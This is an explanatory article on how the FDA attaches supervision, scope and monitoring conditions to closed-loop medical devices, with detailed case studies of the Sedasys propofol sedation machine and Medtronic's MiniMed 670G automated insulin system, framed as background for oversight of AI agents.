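# Human supervision conditions on autonomous medical devices and what they imply for AI agents

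## How regulators attach conditions to devices that treat patients automatically

A closed-loop medical device measures a bodily signal and uses it to adjust treatment without waiting for a person. Some ventilators adjust a patient's oxygen this way, some pumps adjust the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and automated insulin systems adjust insulin day and night for people with diabetes. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices. It often approves them only on the condition that a qualified person supervises the device, that only certain patients may have it, or that the maker keeps collecting results after sales begin. People who write rules for AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks through software tools, with limited human direction) face much the same choice about what to require when they let a machine act by itself.

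### The loop and its parts

The machine has three parts, which the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) calls the sensor, the control algorithm and the actuator. The sensor measures something in the body. The control algorithm compares the measurement with a target and calculates a change in treatment. The actuator, typically a pump or a gas valve, delivers it. The sensor then measures the body's response, and the cycle repeats. Adrienne Lenz (2022), a specialist in device regulation, points out in *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* that this makes the patient the only component of the control system that engineers did not design.

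A simple example is Sedasys, a machine for sedating patients during colonoscopy and similar examinations, which the FDA approved in 2013. It also gave patients oxygen, and adjusted the flow according to their blood oxygen saturation, as estimated by a pulse oximeter. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) gives the rule. At 96 percent or more, the default flow is 2 litres a minute. Below 96 percent the machine raises the flow to 8 litres, and at 88 percent or less to 12. If sedation slows a patient's breathing and the reading drops from 97 to 94 percent, the machine raises the flow from 2 litres to 8 without anyone adjusting it.

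Even this small loop can go wrong in several ways. The oximeter's stated accuracy is plus or minus 2 percentage points when the patient lies still, so a patient whose saturation is really 97 percent can read as 95 and trigger the higher flow. Patients also respond differently to the same treatment, and one patient's response can change during a procedure. A loop that works well can also hide a patient's decline, the FDA warns, because holding a vital sign steady can keep an alarm from sounding. A nurse who watches only the saturation figure sees a tolerable 95 percent and can miss that it now takes four times as much oxygen to keep it there.

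### Which way the machine can move treatment

The FDA uses "level of automation" to mean how much a person takes part in a given treatment decision, but it does not number the levels. For supervision, the most useful way to group devices is by what they can change in the treatment by themselves.

Some devices only display a reading, sound an alarm or suggest a dose, and a person must act before anything reaches the patient. These are not closed-loop devices, although they come close to being so when the person always follows the advice. Other devices can reduce or stop a treatment but cannot raise it above what a person has set, which limits the overdose they can cause. Devices that can also increase treatment have no such limit unless the designer builds one in, so the FDA recommends that manufacturers consider limits on the amount delivered, on the running total (including what the body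 has yet to respond to) and on how fast the rate can change.

The cautious choice depends on the treatment, so these levels do not run from safe to dangerous. Giving less is cautious with a sedative, because too much can stop a patient's breathing, but not with oxygen. A single machine can also operate at several levels. Sedasys raised oxygen on its own, could reduce or suspend the sedative but left increases to the clinician, and responded to low blood pressure only with an alarm. A sensible supervision rule therefore has to name the action it covers.

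### What the FDA can order, and whom the order binds

Not every closed-loop device goes through premarket approval, the strictest of several routes to the American market. Premarket approval is for class III devices. The U.S. Code defines these as devices for which lighter controls cannot give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and which either matter greatly to life or health or present "a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury". The manufacturer submits its studies, manufacturing methods and proposed labeling. The FDA must refuse approval if the evidence does not give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

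In the U.S. Code's section on premarket approval, Congress requires the FDA to judge a device's safety by the conditions of use in its proposed labeling. A machine that would be unsafe if any doctor could use it on any patient can still pass if the label limits it to healthy adults and trained staff. The conditions are part of what the FDA approves, and its finding of safety applies only under those conditions.

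The FDA also has a stronger tool than labeling. Section 515(d)(1)(B)(ii) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets it restrict a device's sale and distribution as a condition of approval, to the extent that section 520(e) would permit. Section 520(e) covers devices whose potential for harm, or whose need for "collateral measures", leaves no other way to assure safety. The FDA may limit such a device to people with particular training or to particular facilities, but only if it determines that safe and effective use requires this. It can require a course in airway management, for example, but it cannot exclude anyone solely because they lack certification from a specialty board.

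All of this binds the manufacturer. *Postapproval Requirements* in the eCFR, the online text of the federal regulations, sets the general rule that no one may make, package, store, label, distribute or advertise a device in a way that conflicts with its approval conditions. That list covers what companies do and does not include treating a patient. Section 515 likewise uses the phrase "sale and distribution", while the word "use" appears in section 520(e), which works through a separate regulation. The FDA's rule on *Postapproval requirements* in the eCFR cites both sections together and refers to restricting "sale, distribution, or use", so the agency plainly thinks its conditions can cover how a device is used in the clinic.

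The FDA has limited power over how doctors use devices, because Congress protected doctors' discretion. Under the U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), nothing in the device law limits a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device on a patient for any condition. The same provision preserves the FDA's power to enforce restrictions on sale, distribution and labeling that it set as conditions of approval. A doctor may lawfully use a device on a kind of patient the label leaves out, but the company may not promote that use. A restriction in the approval order has more force than the label alone, but the FDA still enforces it through the company.

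In 2018 the FDA issued such an order for Essure, a permanent birth-control implant made by Bayer. It restricted sales to providers and facilities that informed patients of the risks, using a checklist that the implanting physician had to sign. Drug Discovery News reported that Bayer had to put the restriction into effect immediately and make sure that providers complied. UPI (2018) reported that the FDA would monitor Bayer's plan and had threatened civil and criminal penalties if the procedures were not followed. The FDA's *Things to Consider Before Getting Breast Implants* describes a similar order for breast implants in 2021, which also required providers to go through a checklist with patients. Although neither product is a closed-loop device, the FDA used the same mechanism for Sedasys, expecting the manufacturer to write the supervision condition into its contracts with hospitals and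 clinics. A regulator that wants to change how clinicians treat patients therefore has to work through the seller, which has commercial reasons not to police its customers very hard.

The last tool is the post-approval study, which the FDA orders as a condition of approval and the manufacturer runs once the device is on sale. The order must state the study's purpose, the number of patients and the reports due. The FDA's *Procedures for Handling Post-Approval Studies Imposed by Premarket Approval Application Order* (2022) recommends enrolling the first patient within six months of protocol approval, half within 18 months and all within 24. If a company fails to comply without a valid reason, the FDA can begin to withdraw approval or order further surveillance, backed by penalties. Withdrawal takes the device away from careful hospitals as well as careless ones, and it doesn't deter a company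 that has already given up on the product. The FDA's example of a study it would terminate is one where sales have stopped and the sponsor has withdrawn its application, which leaves the study's question unanswered.

### Supervision, scope and monitoring

The conditions that come out of these tools fall into three kinds, and each answers a different worry.

A supervision condition requires a specified kind of person to operate the device, watch it or be available while it is in use. It is meant to ensure that someone nearby can take over if something happens that the device's designers did not plan for, such as a loose sensor or an unusual reaction to a drug.

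With a scope limit, the FDA confines the device to certain patients, procedures, doses or settings. These limits address gaps in evidence. A control algorithm tuned on healthy adults may overshoot in a frail patient, and supervision can't make up for not knowing how that patient will respond. Doctors can use the freedom described above to go beyond a limit that exists only on the label, but not one built into the software. A software limit also applies even if the user hasn't read the manual. In the FDA's example, a machine that controls oxygen and anesthetic gas should never let the oxygen fall below 21 percent, roughly the share in ordinary air.

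Regulators require monitoring, chiefly through post-approval studies and regular reports, to detect harms that are too rare for a trial to catch or that appear only in everyday practice. If a device seriously injures one patient in 1,000, a trial of 1,000 patients has about a 37 percent chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of recording no such injury. Monitoring doesn't protect the patient being treated now, but regulators can use the results to judge whether the other conditions are too loose or tighter than necessary.

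### The FDA's 2023 guidance

For most of this history, the FDA had no general guidance document on closed-loop control. It held a public workshop in 2015, published a draft in December 2021 and issued the final guidance on September 29, 2023. The guidance is nonbinding, so "should" means a recommendation, and a company may satisfy the law another way. As of February 2026, the FDA still listed the 2023 text as final. A cover note refers manufacturers to a new quality-management rule that took effect that month, but the recommendations still stand.

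Much of the document concerns engineering, but it also observes that automation can turn an active operator into a passive one. The FDA names four resulting hazards. Automation bias is the tendency to believe the machine without checking, and complacency is watching it less often or less closely because it seems reliable. Operators can also lose track of what the patient and the machine are doing, and their skills can fade once the machine makes all the routine decisions. To counter these hazards, the agency recommends a display that shows which mode the device is in, how much treatment it has given, and when it is nearing the limit of what it can control, such as when a pump has run at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target.

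When the loop fails, the device should enter a fallback mode that the designer has set in advance. For example, if a sensor comes loose while a pump is delivering a drug, the pump might continue at a preset rate and alert the operator. The operator then needs to know why the mode changed, how much drug the patient has had, what the vital signs have been and how to fix the fault. The device should not impede a safe takeover, and the designer should allow for the operator's reaction time. When automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the operator to enter how much drug they gave by hand in the meantime, or its running total will be wrong.

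The FDA suggests that, beyond learning the controls, trainees may need to experience complacency, automation bias and failed alarms in simulation before they encounter them with a patient. Labeling should explain the device's operation in enough detail for users to recognize when it is reaching its limits, and should state what the device does not do and what the user is responsible for.

If the label tells the user to spot an emerging danger and step in, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer supply test results showing that relying on the user adequately controls the risk. The guidance gives this only one sentence, but it deserves more attention because it means the human safeguard needs evidence just as the pump does. The FDA expects fairly modest evidence, however. Such tests usually take place in simulation, and the agency concedes that user errors are not always predictable until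 people use the device in realistic conditions. It makes no specific recommendations on clinical study design, and Lenz remarked of the draft that clinical testing did not seem to be a major focus. Industry comments did little to change the document's approach to risk. The revisions that Al-Faruque (2023) describes in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* mostly add examples of devices and of sensor faults. For machine learning, the FDA asks for a description of the model and its training data, and otherwise invites manufacturers to discuss their plans with the agency.

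### Four tests of meaningful oversight

A person can formally satisfy a supervision condition and still be unable to help. Oversight is meaningful when the supervisor has the information, time, skill and authority to notice a fault and change the outcome. The FDA's recommendations on displays, reaction time, training and takeover give details for each of these four requirements, although the FDA does not list them or use the phrase "meaningful oversight".

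A supervisor has enough information if they can see the patient's condition and what the machine is doing about it, including any treatment that is keeping a reading normal. They have enough time if they can notice a fault, decide what to do and act before it causes harm. They have the skill if they can recognize the problem and carry out the treatment by hand, even after the machine has done it for the previous 200 patients. They have the authority if the controls let them stop or override the device and their workplace lets them do so without first persuading someone senior.

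Strength on one test does not make up for weakness on another. A specialist two rooms away may have all the necessary skill and authority but learn of the trouble only when someone calls for help. A regulator can require skill fairly easily by naming a course or a profession. Information and time are harder to require because they depend on how the manufacturer built the display and how many other tasks the hospital has given the supervisor.

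## What the FDA required of the Sedasys sedation machine

Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson, designed Sedasys so that a gastroenterologist and a nurse could sedate patients with propofol. Propofol is an intravenous sedative that takes effect and wears off quickly, which suits an examination lasting about 20 minutes. In larger amounts it produces general anesthesia, in which patients do not respond even to pain and may stop breathing. The drug's label therefore limits it to people trained to give general anesthesia, as the FDA noted when it approved the machine. Gastroenterology teams without such training used an older combination, usually midazolam with an opioid such as fentanyl, which leaves patients drowsy for longer. The FDA had to decide whether a machine that monitored the patient and held back the drug could replace some of the missing training.

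### How the machine gave the drug

The patient was connected to monitors for oxygen saturation, breathing, heart rhythm and blood pressure, and held a small handset. Many patients first had a single dose of fentanyl. About three minutes later, the doctor chose a starting rate for the propofol, which had to be between 25 and 75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, according to *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017), an account of the machine's use at a Seattle hospital. From that rate and the patient's weight, the machine calculated a loading dose, a larger initial amount that makes the drug take effect sooner. It pumped this in over three minutes, then continued at the chosen rate. It calculated another loading dose each time the clinician changed the rate, according to *An assessment of computer-assisted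 personalized sedation* (Pambianco, Whitten and colleagues, 2008), a report of an early study.

If the patient was briefly uncomfortable, the clinician could press a button for an extra dose of 0.25 milligrams per kilogram. For an 80-kilogram patient, that is 20 milligrams, delivered in about 16 seconds. The infusion at its highest starting rate would take more than three minutes to deliver the same amount.

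The machine limited how quickly a clinician could give more of the drug. It blocked another rate increase for three minutes after the last one, and another extra dose for 90 seconds. Lin and colleagues add that no single increase could exceed 50 micrograms per kilogram per minute and that the rate could never exceed 200. The lockouts were meant to prevent stacking, where a clinician gives more of a drug before the last amount has taken effect. They were still fairly permissive. A clinician who gave an extra dose every 90 seconds would add about 167 micrograms per kilogram per minute to the infusion, more than twice the highest starting rate.

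The handset tested whether the patient was still responsive. Every three to five minutes the machine gave a spoken prompt and vibrated the handset, and the patient was supposed to squeeze it. If the patient squeezed slowly or not at all, the machine limited how far the clinician could raise the infusion rate. When deafness, severe arthritis or an amputation prevented a patient from doing the test, the machine prompted the clinician to check responsiveness and enter the result. The company tried this substitute on 20 patients in its early studies, and the FDA judged the results similar to those with the handset.

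Yellow alarms gave the team early warning. When oxygen saturation fell to 92 percent or breathing began to fail, the machine suspended the infusion, then restarted it by itself at a lower rate once the reading recovered. A red alarm for apnea (a pause in breathing) or for saturation of 85 percent or less stopped the propofol until a clinician restarted it by hand. The machine also raised the oxygen flow in the steps described earlier, and it would not give propofol without an oxygen supply. Pambianco and colleagues report that it also prompted the patient to take a deep breath.

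The machine kept infusing the sedative during red alarms for heart rate or blood pressure. Low blood pressure during a colonoscopy can come from a vasovagal reaction, the reflex behind ordinary fainting. The FDA accepted that cutting the sedative might then be the wrong treatment and left that decision to the doctor.

Sedasys restarted the drug after a yellow alarm and gave loading doses automatically, but it based both on a rate that a clinician had entered, so only a clinician could raise the dose. Talmage Egan, an anesthesiologist who had advised the company, describes Sedasys in *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)* as an infusion pump and a set of monitors joined by an alarm system that can hold back the drug. Lin and colleagues go further and say that Sedasys was not a closed-loop system, while a review, *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, calls it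 one. The machine could hold back the sedative on its own but could not raise the dose, and the disagreement is mostly about whether that is enough to count as closed-loop.

### Extra doses during an alarm

The sources disagree more seriously about the extra-dose button. According to the FDA, a clinician could still give an extra dose during a yellow or red alarm, though the machine displayed a warning if low oxygen or apnea had set off the alarm. The agency called it "noteworthy" that only the 90-second lockout, and not low oxygen, apnea or an unresponsive patient, could block an extra dose. Lin and colleagues instead say that poor breathing, low oxygen or a failed squeeze test would prevent both rate increases and extra doses.

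Both accounts could be right about different versions of the machine. The FDA approved changes to its hardware, firmware and software in June 2014, according to beudamed's *P080009 S001*, a copy of the agency's entry. The Seattle hospital began using Sedasys that September. The entry does not show whether the changes affected the extra-dose button, so this explanation is only a guess. Lin and colleagues may also have confused the rules for rate increases with the rules for extra doses. The FDA's account is the better guide to the machine it judged in 2013, because its reviewers worked from the trial data.

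Clinicians used the button often. In the main trial they gave at least one extra dose in 267 of 347 colonoscopies, or 77 percent, and these doses made up 27 percent of all the propofol given. The machine could only advise on them. That is defensible, since a clinician who can see the patient may have a good reason to override an alarm. But it also means that the person at the bedside could cause oversedation as well as being the main protection against it, so the FDA had strong reason to care who that person was.

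### What the trials showed

The company first tested the machine on 96 patients in Virginia and Belgium. An anesthesiologist ran it for half of them, and a doctor and nurse ran it for the rest with an anesthesiologist present. Pambianco and colleagues, whose study the company sponsored, reported on the 48 patients whom the doctor-nurse teams sedated. Three had a drop in oxygen, 18 had at least one pause in breathing longer than 30 seconds, and none needed help with breathing. The anesthesiologists later reviewed more than 21,000 of the machine's decisions and agreed with all the clinically significant ones. Based on the two studies, the FDA allowed the main trial to go ahead without an anesthesiologist present.

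That trial ran from March to October 2007 at eight American sites. Investigators randomly assigned 1,000 adults, nearly all in fairly good health, to Sedasys (496) or to the older drug combination (504). In both groups a nurse without training in general anesthesia gave the sedation under a gastroenterologist's direction. Everyone knew which treatment each patient was getting, and each site chose its own doses for the comparison group.

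The main measure was a score for low oxygen. It counted episodes in which saturation stayed below 90 percent for more than 15 seconds, and combined how often they happened, how long they lasted and how deep they went. A patient who spent one minute at 85 percent, five points below the threshold, would score about 300. The FDA reported these results:

| | Colonoscopy, Sedasys (358 patients) | Colonoscopy, older drugs (363) | Upper endoscopy, Sedasys (138) | Upper endoscopy, older drugs (141) |
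|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean low-oxygen score | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Patients with an episode of low oxygen | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Patients with apnea over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| Mean recovery time in minutes | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Doctors' satisfaction out of 100 | 92.4 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 77.0 |

The difference in the low-oxygen score was statistically significant in colonoscopy (p = 0.004) but not in upper endoscopy (p = 0.315), where the doctor passes the scope down the throat to examine the stomach. A few very bad episodes dominated the averages, and two of the eight sites had much higher scores than the rest in both groups. The colonoscopy result still held when the analysts removed those sites, and when they removed patients with extreme scores.

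Patients on Sedasys stopped breathing about as often as those in the comparison group, but their oxygen saturation fell less often. One likely reason is that Sedasys automatically raised the oxygen flow as soon as saturation slipped. The investigators tried to make the comparison fair by giving everyone in the other group at least 2 litres of oxygen a minute, but the protocol did not require their nurses to raise the flow when saturation fell. Part of the machine's advantage may therefore come from extra oxygen rather than better control of the sedative. Patients benefit either way, but extra oxygen does little to show that a nurse can safely handle propofol.

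The FDA worried about how deeply some patients in the trial were sedated. The trial's staff scored responsiveness from 5 (awake) to 0. A patient at 1 responds only to a hard squeeze of the trapezius, the muscle between neck and shoulder. A patient at 0 does not respond even to that, and the investigators equated this score with general anesthesia. Twelve of the 496 Sedasys patients (2.4 percent) scored 1 or 0 at least once, as did 5 of the 504 patients in the comparison group (1.0 percent). Five Sedasys patients reached general anesthesia, against one in the comparison group.

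These numbers are small, and the gap between 12 and 5 is not statistically significant by the usual standard (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09). The average time spent too deeply sedated was nearly the same in both groups. No Sedasys patient died or went to hospital, and the one patient in the trial who needed a mask and bag to breathe was in the comparison group. But a regulator looking for harm doesn't have to wait for a p-value below 0.05, especially when the drug's label warns about the event in question. The trial supports the claim that patients had less trouble with oxygen on Sedasys than on midazolam and an opioid. It provides much less evidence about what would happen when a patient on propofol became too deeply sedated and did not quickly return to a lighter level.

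### From refusal to approval

On May 28, 2009, an FDA advisory panel of outside experts voted 8 to 2 that the application was approvable with conditions. The panel agreed unanimously that one person with at least a nurse's training should be assigned solely to monitor the device and manage the patient's airway. It voted 9 to 1 for training that included advanced airway management, and 9 to 0, with one abstention, for a controlled launch and a study once the device was on sale. A proposal to limit the machine to patients aged 70 or under passed 6 to 4. Another member proposed excluding upper endoscopy, but nobody seconded it. The FDA's record of the panel's conditions does not include a requirement for an anesthesia professional on site.

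The FDA rejected Sedasys in a letter of February 26, 2010. AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reported that the company was "disappointed" and had requested an appeal. The company petitioned for review in March. Regulators in Europe and Canada approved Sedasys in May, but the FDA's device center issued a formal denial in October. In November, the Commissioner's office agreed to send the dispute to a new panel of nine experts.

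The notice of that panel's meeting, FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011), gives both sides' arguments. The device center called the episodes of deep sedation a "serious safety signal" and wanted to restrict the machine to people trained in general anesthesia, which would have removed the reason for buying it. The company replied that the five patients who reached general anesthesia did so briefly, that none of them had apnea or low oxygen, and that the machine's safeguards were meant to keep such episodes from getting worse.

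They also disagreed about the comparison group. The device center wanted a trial comparing Sedasys used by gastroenterology teams with propofol given by people trained in general anesthesia. The company thought Sedasys should be compared with the drugs it would replace. Both comparisons were reasonable. The company's trial was a good way to find out whether Sedasys was better than midazolam, which would matter to a patient at a clinic that uses midazolam. But the company was also asking the FDA to let gastroenterology teams give a restricted drug, and its trial could not show how their results compared with those of the people already allowed to give it.

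The company argued that the trial had validated its training program, because the investigators had taken the training and their patients had done well. The device center answered that nobody had run a study designed to test the training by its results in patients. The center had the better argument. Very few of the 496 patients got into difficulty, so their good outcomes are weak evidence about how trained nurses handle difficulty.

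The new panel never met because the company withdrew its petition on November 28, 2011, about two weeks before the hearing (second FDA notice of the same title, 2011). The trade newsletter The Gray Sheet reported in *FDA To Re-Open J&J’s Rejected Sedasys PMA Without Dispute Panel Input* that the FDA had agreed to look at the application again. The company and the FDA therefore settled by negotiation whether five brief episodes of general anesthesia were a clinically significant danger, a question that independent experts were about to answer in public.

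Looking back in 2013, the FDA listed three concerns that had remained after the 2009 panel:

- The episodes of deeper-than-intended sedation did not support departing from the propofol label by widening the group of people who may give the drug.
- The company's training in how to manage such episodes was inadequate, because the company had neither proposed nor run a study of its effect on patient outcomes.
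- A course in advanced airway skills was not enough to make propofol safe in the hands of people without training in general anesthesia, and no suitable outcome study had tested that course either.

All three are about the people using the machine. The agency did not object to the pump, the sensors or the control algorithm, and the company had passed its engineering tests, including a usability test with 25 nurses.

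On February 29, 2012, the FDA sent an approvable letter, which tells a company what it must still do to win approval. The agency asked for an adequate training program on episodes of deep sedation. An outside body, the International Society of Anaesthetic Pharmacologists, developed one with online teaching and five simulated emergencies. The company also accepted a restriction on where the machine could operate, and the FDA approved Sedasys on May 3, 2013.

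### The conditions of the 2013 approval

The FDA approved Sedasys only for patients aged 18 or over in classes I and II of the American Society of Anesthesiologists' scale of physical health, which cover healthy people and those with mild illness. It could be used only for colonoscopy and upper endoscopy, and only to produce minimal to moderate sedation with 1 percent propofol. The agency ruled out patients who were pregnant or breastfeeding, had a full stomach, or were allergic to propofol, fentanyl, eggs or soy.

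These limits did not fully match the evidence. The trial included only 28 patients in class III, who have more serious illness, and the FDA sensibly left that class out. It replaced the panel's age limit with the health classes, so a fit 75-year-old qualified. It kept upper endoscopy even though the main result for that procedure was not significant, reasoning that colonoscopy takes longer and so was more likely to expose problems with sedation. The trial also excluded people with a body mass index of 35 or more or diagnosed sleep apnea, both of which can make breathing under sedation harder. Neither exclusion appears in the approved indication or the list of contraindications, although the required training covers how to recognize high-risk patients.

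Under the warning on the Sedasys label, the person who watches the patient and controls the drug "should not be involved in the conduct of the procedure". The American Society of Anesthesiologists likewise says that whenever propofol is used, the person monitoring the patient should be "completely dedicated to that task". The panel had wanted a team of three, but the FDA decided that the number of nurses in the room didn't matter as long as one person had no other job.

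The operator also needed training in how propofol, given by a machine of this type, affects the heart and breathing. The FDA specified the content:

1. the pharmacology of propofol;
2. how to identify high-risk patients;
3. how to recognize that sedation is deepening, and how to bring the patient back to the intended level;
4. how to use capnometry, the measurement of carbon dioxide in the breath, to judge whether the patient is breathing enough;
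5. how to manage a blocked airway or weak breathing.

The last condition set Sedasys apart. The FDA restricted the machine to settings where a practitioner trained in general anesthesia was immediately available to the user "for assistance or consultation as needed". This meant having an anesthesia professional "available on site to respond to an emergency situation". The label had to repeat the requirement, in addition to the contract clause described earlier. Johnson & Johnson announced in *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013) that it would offer Sedasys to facilities that met the requirement.

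The definition does not specify a response time in minutes, whether the professional may be in the middle of another operation, or how many Sedasys rooms one person may cover. Because help comes "as needed", the bedside team decides when to ask for it. Getting help therefore still depends on the bedside operator's attention, which a different condition addressed.

The conditions also differ in legal force, and the one the panel unanimously demanded in 2009, a dedicated bedside operator, is the weaker. It became a "should" in a label warning, so a hospital that let its Sedasys nurse help with a biopsy would have been going against the label. The requirement for an on-site anesthesia professional became a formal restriction on sale, backed by a contract clause, so a hospital without one in the building was not supposed to have the machine at all.

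### Why the FDA added an anesthesia professional

The FDA had let 496 people have Sedasys in the trial with no anesthesiologist present, and none of them came to serious harm. The agency then decided that the machine was safe only with an anesthesiologist nearby. This condition seems odd at first, and the company could reasonably have felt that it had met the FDA's standard and then been given a stricter one.

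The FDA's position makes more sense given what it knew at each stage. It permitted the trial on the basis of 96 patients, without finding that clinics could safely work the same way. The trial had protections that ordinary practice lacks: selected sites, narrower entry rules, and an independent committee that met four times to check for harm. The trial then revealed the episodes of general anesthesia.

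The trial also could not rule out rare but serious injuries. If one Sedasys patient in 170 suffered a serious injury, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none among the trial's 496 Sedasys patients. An injury rate that high would be unacceptable for a routine examination of healthy people, and Johnson & Johnson estimated that 15 million Americans were candidates for the procedures.

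The FDA's main stated reason for requiring an anesthesia professional nearby was that the approval relied on a new training program that had not yet been tested in clinics. The agency said it remained to be seen whether such a course could replace the hands-on experience of anesthesiologists and nurse anesthetists, and it wanted someone with conventional training close by until clinical data showed whether it could. It ordered two post-approval studies that might allow it to drop the requirement.

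The final condition was also a compromise. In 2010 the device center had wanted a person trained in general anesthesia to run the machine. In 2013 it required only that such a person be in the building, so the doctor and nurse kept control but had someone to call. This was still stricter than anything the panel had asked for.

The FDA rejected the company's training because nobody had tested it against patient outcomes, but then relied on having an anesthesia professional on site, a safeguard that nobody had tested that way either. Neither group in the trial had an anesthesia professional on hand, so the trial could not show how much one would help, and the FDA cited no other study that did. The best defense of the agency is that the propofol label already required training in general anesthesia. The company was asking for an exception, so it was reasonable to keep part of the old protection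 until the company had shown that patients could do without it. That justifies caution about removing anesthesia professionals altogether, but it doesn't establish that a professional somewhere on site, waiting for a call, would provide much of the protection that the training requirement was meant to provide.

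## Automated insulin delivery, where the patient is the supervisor

Three years after it approved Sedasys, the FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, a device for people with type 1 diabetes that could increase their insulin dose by itself, at home, while they slept. The agency did not require a clinician to be nearby. People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lowers glucose (sugar) in the blood, so they must take it for life. With too little insulin, glucose rises and acids can build up in the blood, a dangerous condition called diabetic ketoacidosis. With too much, glucose falls too low (hypoglycemia), and the person can become confused, have a seizure or pass out.

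Sedasys was meant to do some of an anesthesia professional's work. But people with type 1 diabetes, or their parents, already chose insulin doses several times a day with no professional watching. The 670G took over part of that job and left them to supervise the device.

### How the 670G worked

A healthy pancreas releases a little insulin all the time and more at meals. An insulin pump imitates this with a slow background flow, the basal rate, and larger single doses, or boluses, for food. On the 670G, a sensor under the skin measured glucose every five minutes, and in "Auto Mode" the control algorithm used the readings to raise, lower or stop the basal flow. *Closed-loop systems* (Kadiyala, Hovorka and Boughton, 2024) classifies the algorithm as a proportional-integral-derivative controller with insulin feedback. This type of controller bases the dose on how far glucose is from its target,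 how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Insulin feedback reduces the dose while earlier insulin is still working. Other things being equal, the pump gives more insulin when glucose is at 180 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL) and rising than when it is at 180 and falling.

The system was a "hybrid" closed loop because the wearer still handled meals. Before eating, the wearer estimated the carbohydrate in the food, entered it and requested a bolus. Insulin from a pump takes time to pass from under the skin into the bloodstream, so an algorithm that responds only after the sensor detects a meal delivers insulin too late.

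Wearers also had to check the sensor against their blood glucose by pricking a finger and entering the result two to four times a day, according to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* (Nallicheri, Mahoney and colleagues, 2022).

The 670G left Auto Mode when its internal checks failed. The FDA describes the sequence for the 670G's successor, the 780G. If the sensor data are inadequate, or the pump has delivered insulin at its minimum or maximum rate for too long, it switches to a fixed rate that is safe for that patient. Automatic control resumes if the problem clears within 90 minutes. Otherwise the pump switches to manual mode and the wearer has to take over, even at night.

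### The conditions of approval

According to the *Premarket Approval (PMA)* entry for the 670G, the FDA received the application on June 16, 2016, expedited its review and approved the system on September 28. In its approval letter, the FDA (2016) limited the 670G to prescription use by people aged 14 and over with type 1 diabetes.

Under the same legal power it had used for Sedasys, the FDA also made Medtronic print a warning in all advertising and near the front of the manual. The warning stated that the system "may not be safe for use in children under the age of 7". It said that the device should not be used by children that young or by anyone who needed less than 8 units of insulin a day, the minimum for the device to operate safely. The label had to state what training or experience practitioners needed, although the letter did not prescribe a course for wearers. Medtronic also had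 to run a one-year controlled study after approval. It had to report how many devices it sold each year so that the FDA could judge how common any reported injuries were.

Medtronic was still testing the system in children aged 7 to 13, so the FDA had approved it only for patients 14 and older. The FDA warned families against using it only for children under 7, because of a known problem with the machine at that age. A doctor could lawfully prescribe it to a ten-year-old.

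Under the approved instructions, the algorithm could change the insulin dose using sensor readings all day, but a wearer who wanted to change treatment by hand was supposed to do a finger-stick test first. The letter gives no reason for the difference. A likely reason is that the algorithm makes small changes and can revise them five minutes later, while a person might give a large bolus based on one inaccurate reading.

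### Choosing the supervisor by choosing the patient

With Sedasys, the FDA could set separate requirements for the nurse's training and the patient's health. With an insulin pump, the patient is usually the supervisor, so a limit on who may wear the device also limits who may supervise it. According to the FDA's *MiniMed 780G System*, the device is not for people who can't see, hear or recognize its alarms, or who won't stay in contact with their healthcare provider. The approved labeling also advises against pumps for children without a caregiver who can operate one safely.

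In some ways the wearer is well placed to supervise. Nobody has more authority over the pump or more reason to care about the result, and the wearer can often feel their glucose falling as well as read it. But the system's most dangerous error, delivering too much insulin, can leave the wearer unable to supervise, whereas a propofol overdose from a sedation machine doesn't impair the supervising nurse. Someone with severe hypoglycemia may be too confused to treat it or ask for help, and someone asleep may not notice it at all.

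Medtronic's trials protected participants against this. The main trial of the 780G, reported in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Carlson, Sherr and colleagues, 2022), required a caregiver in the same building at night and excluded people who had recently had a severe episode of hypoglycemia or who could not sense one coming. The FDA dropped the caregiver requirement for the 780G, and its list of people who should not use the device does not include those who live alone. With Sedasys, the agency had added a backup person after a trial without one.

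Clinicians can also turn away patients they expect to be poor supervisors, but they don't predict this very well. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* (Nefs, 2022) describes a trial of ordinary insulin pumps in which staff admitted that they normally chose patients partly by education and grasp of technology. When the trial assigned pumps at random, several patients proved these judgments wrong. In research on automated systems, some people who had managed their diabetes badly adapted easily and benefited greatly, while people with very tight control found it hard not to interfere with the algorithm.

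### The trials and the falling age limit

Medtronic tested the 670G on 94 adults and 30 adolescents (the FDA counts 123 participants). They used the system for two weeks with automatic control off, then for three months with it on, and there was no separate comparison group. The main measures were time in range (the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL) and HbA1c (a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months). A later trial tested children aged 7 to 13 in much the same way. The results below come from Nallicheri and colleagues, except for time in Auto Mode, which comes from Carlson and colleagues.

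| | Adults (94) | Adolescents (30) | Children 7–13 (105) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range, before and after | 68.8% to 73.8% | 60.4% to 67.2% | 56.2% to 65.0% |
| HbA1c, before and after | 7.3% to 6.8% | 7.7% to 7.1% | 7.9% to 7.5% |
| Median time in Auto Mode | 88.0% | 75.8% | 80.6% |

Adults gained 1.2 hours a day in range. Their time below 70 mg/dL fell from 6.4 to 3.4 percent, so the system did not raise average time in range simply by giving more insulin. But the study design can't separate the algorithm's effect from that of training and close attention by study staff.

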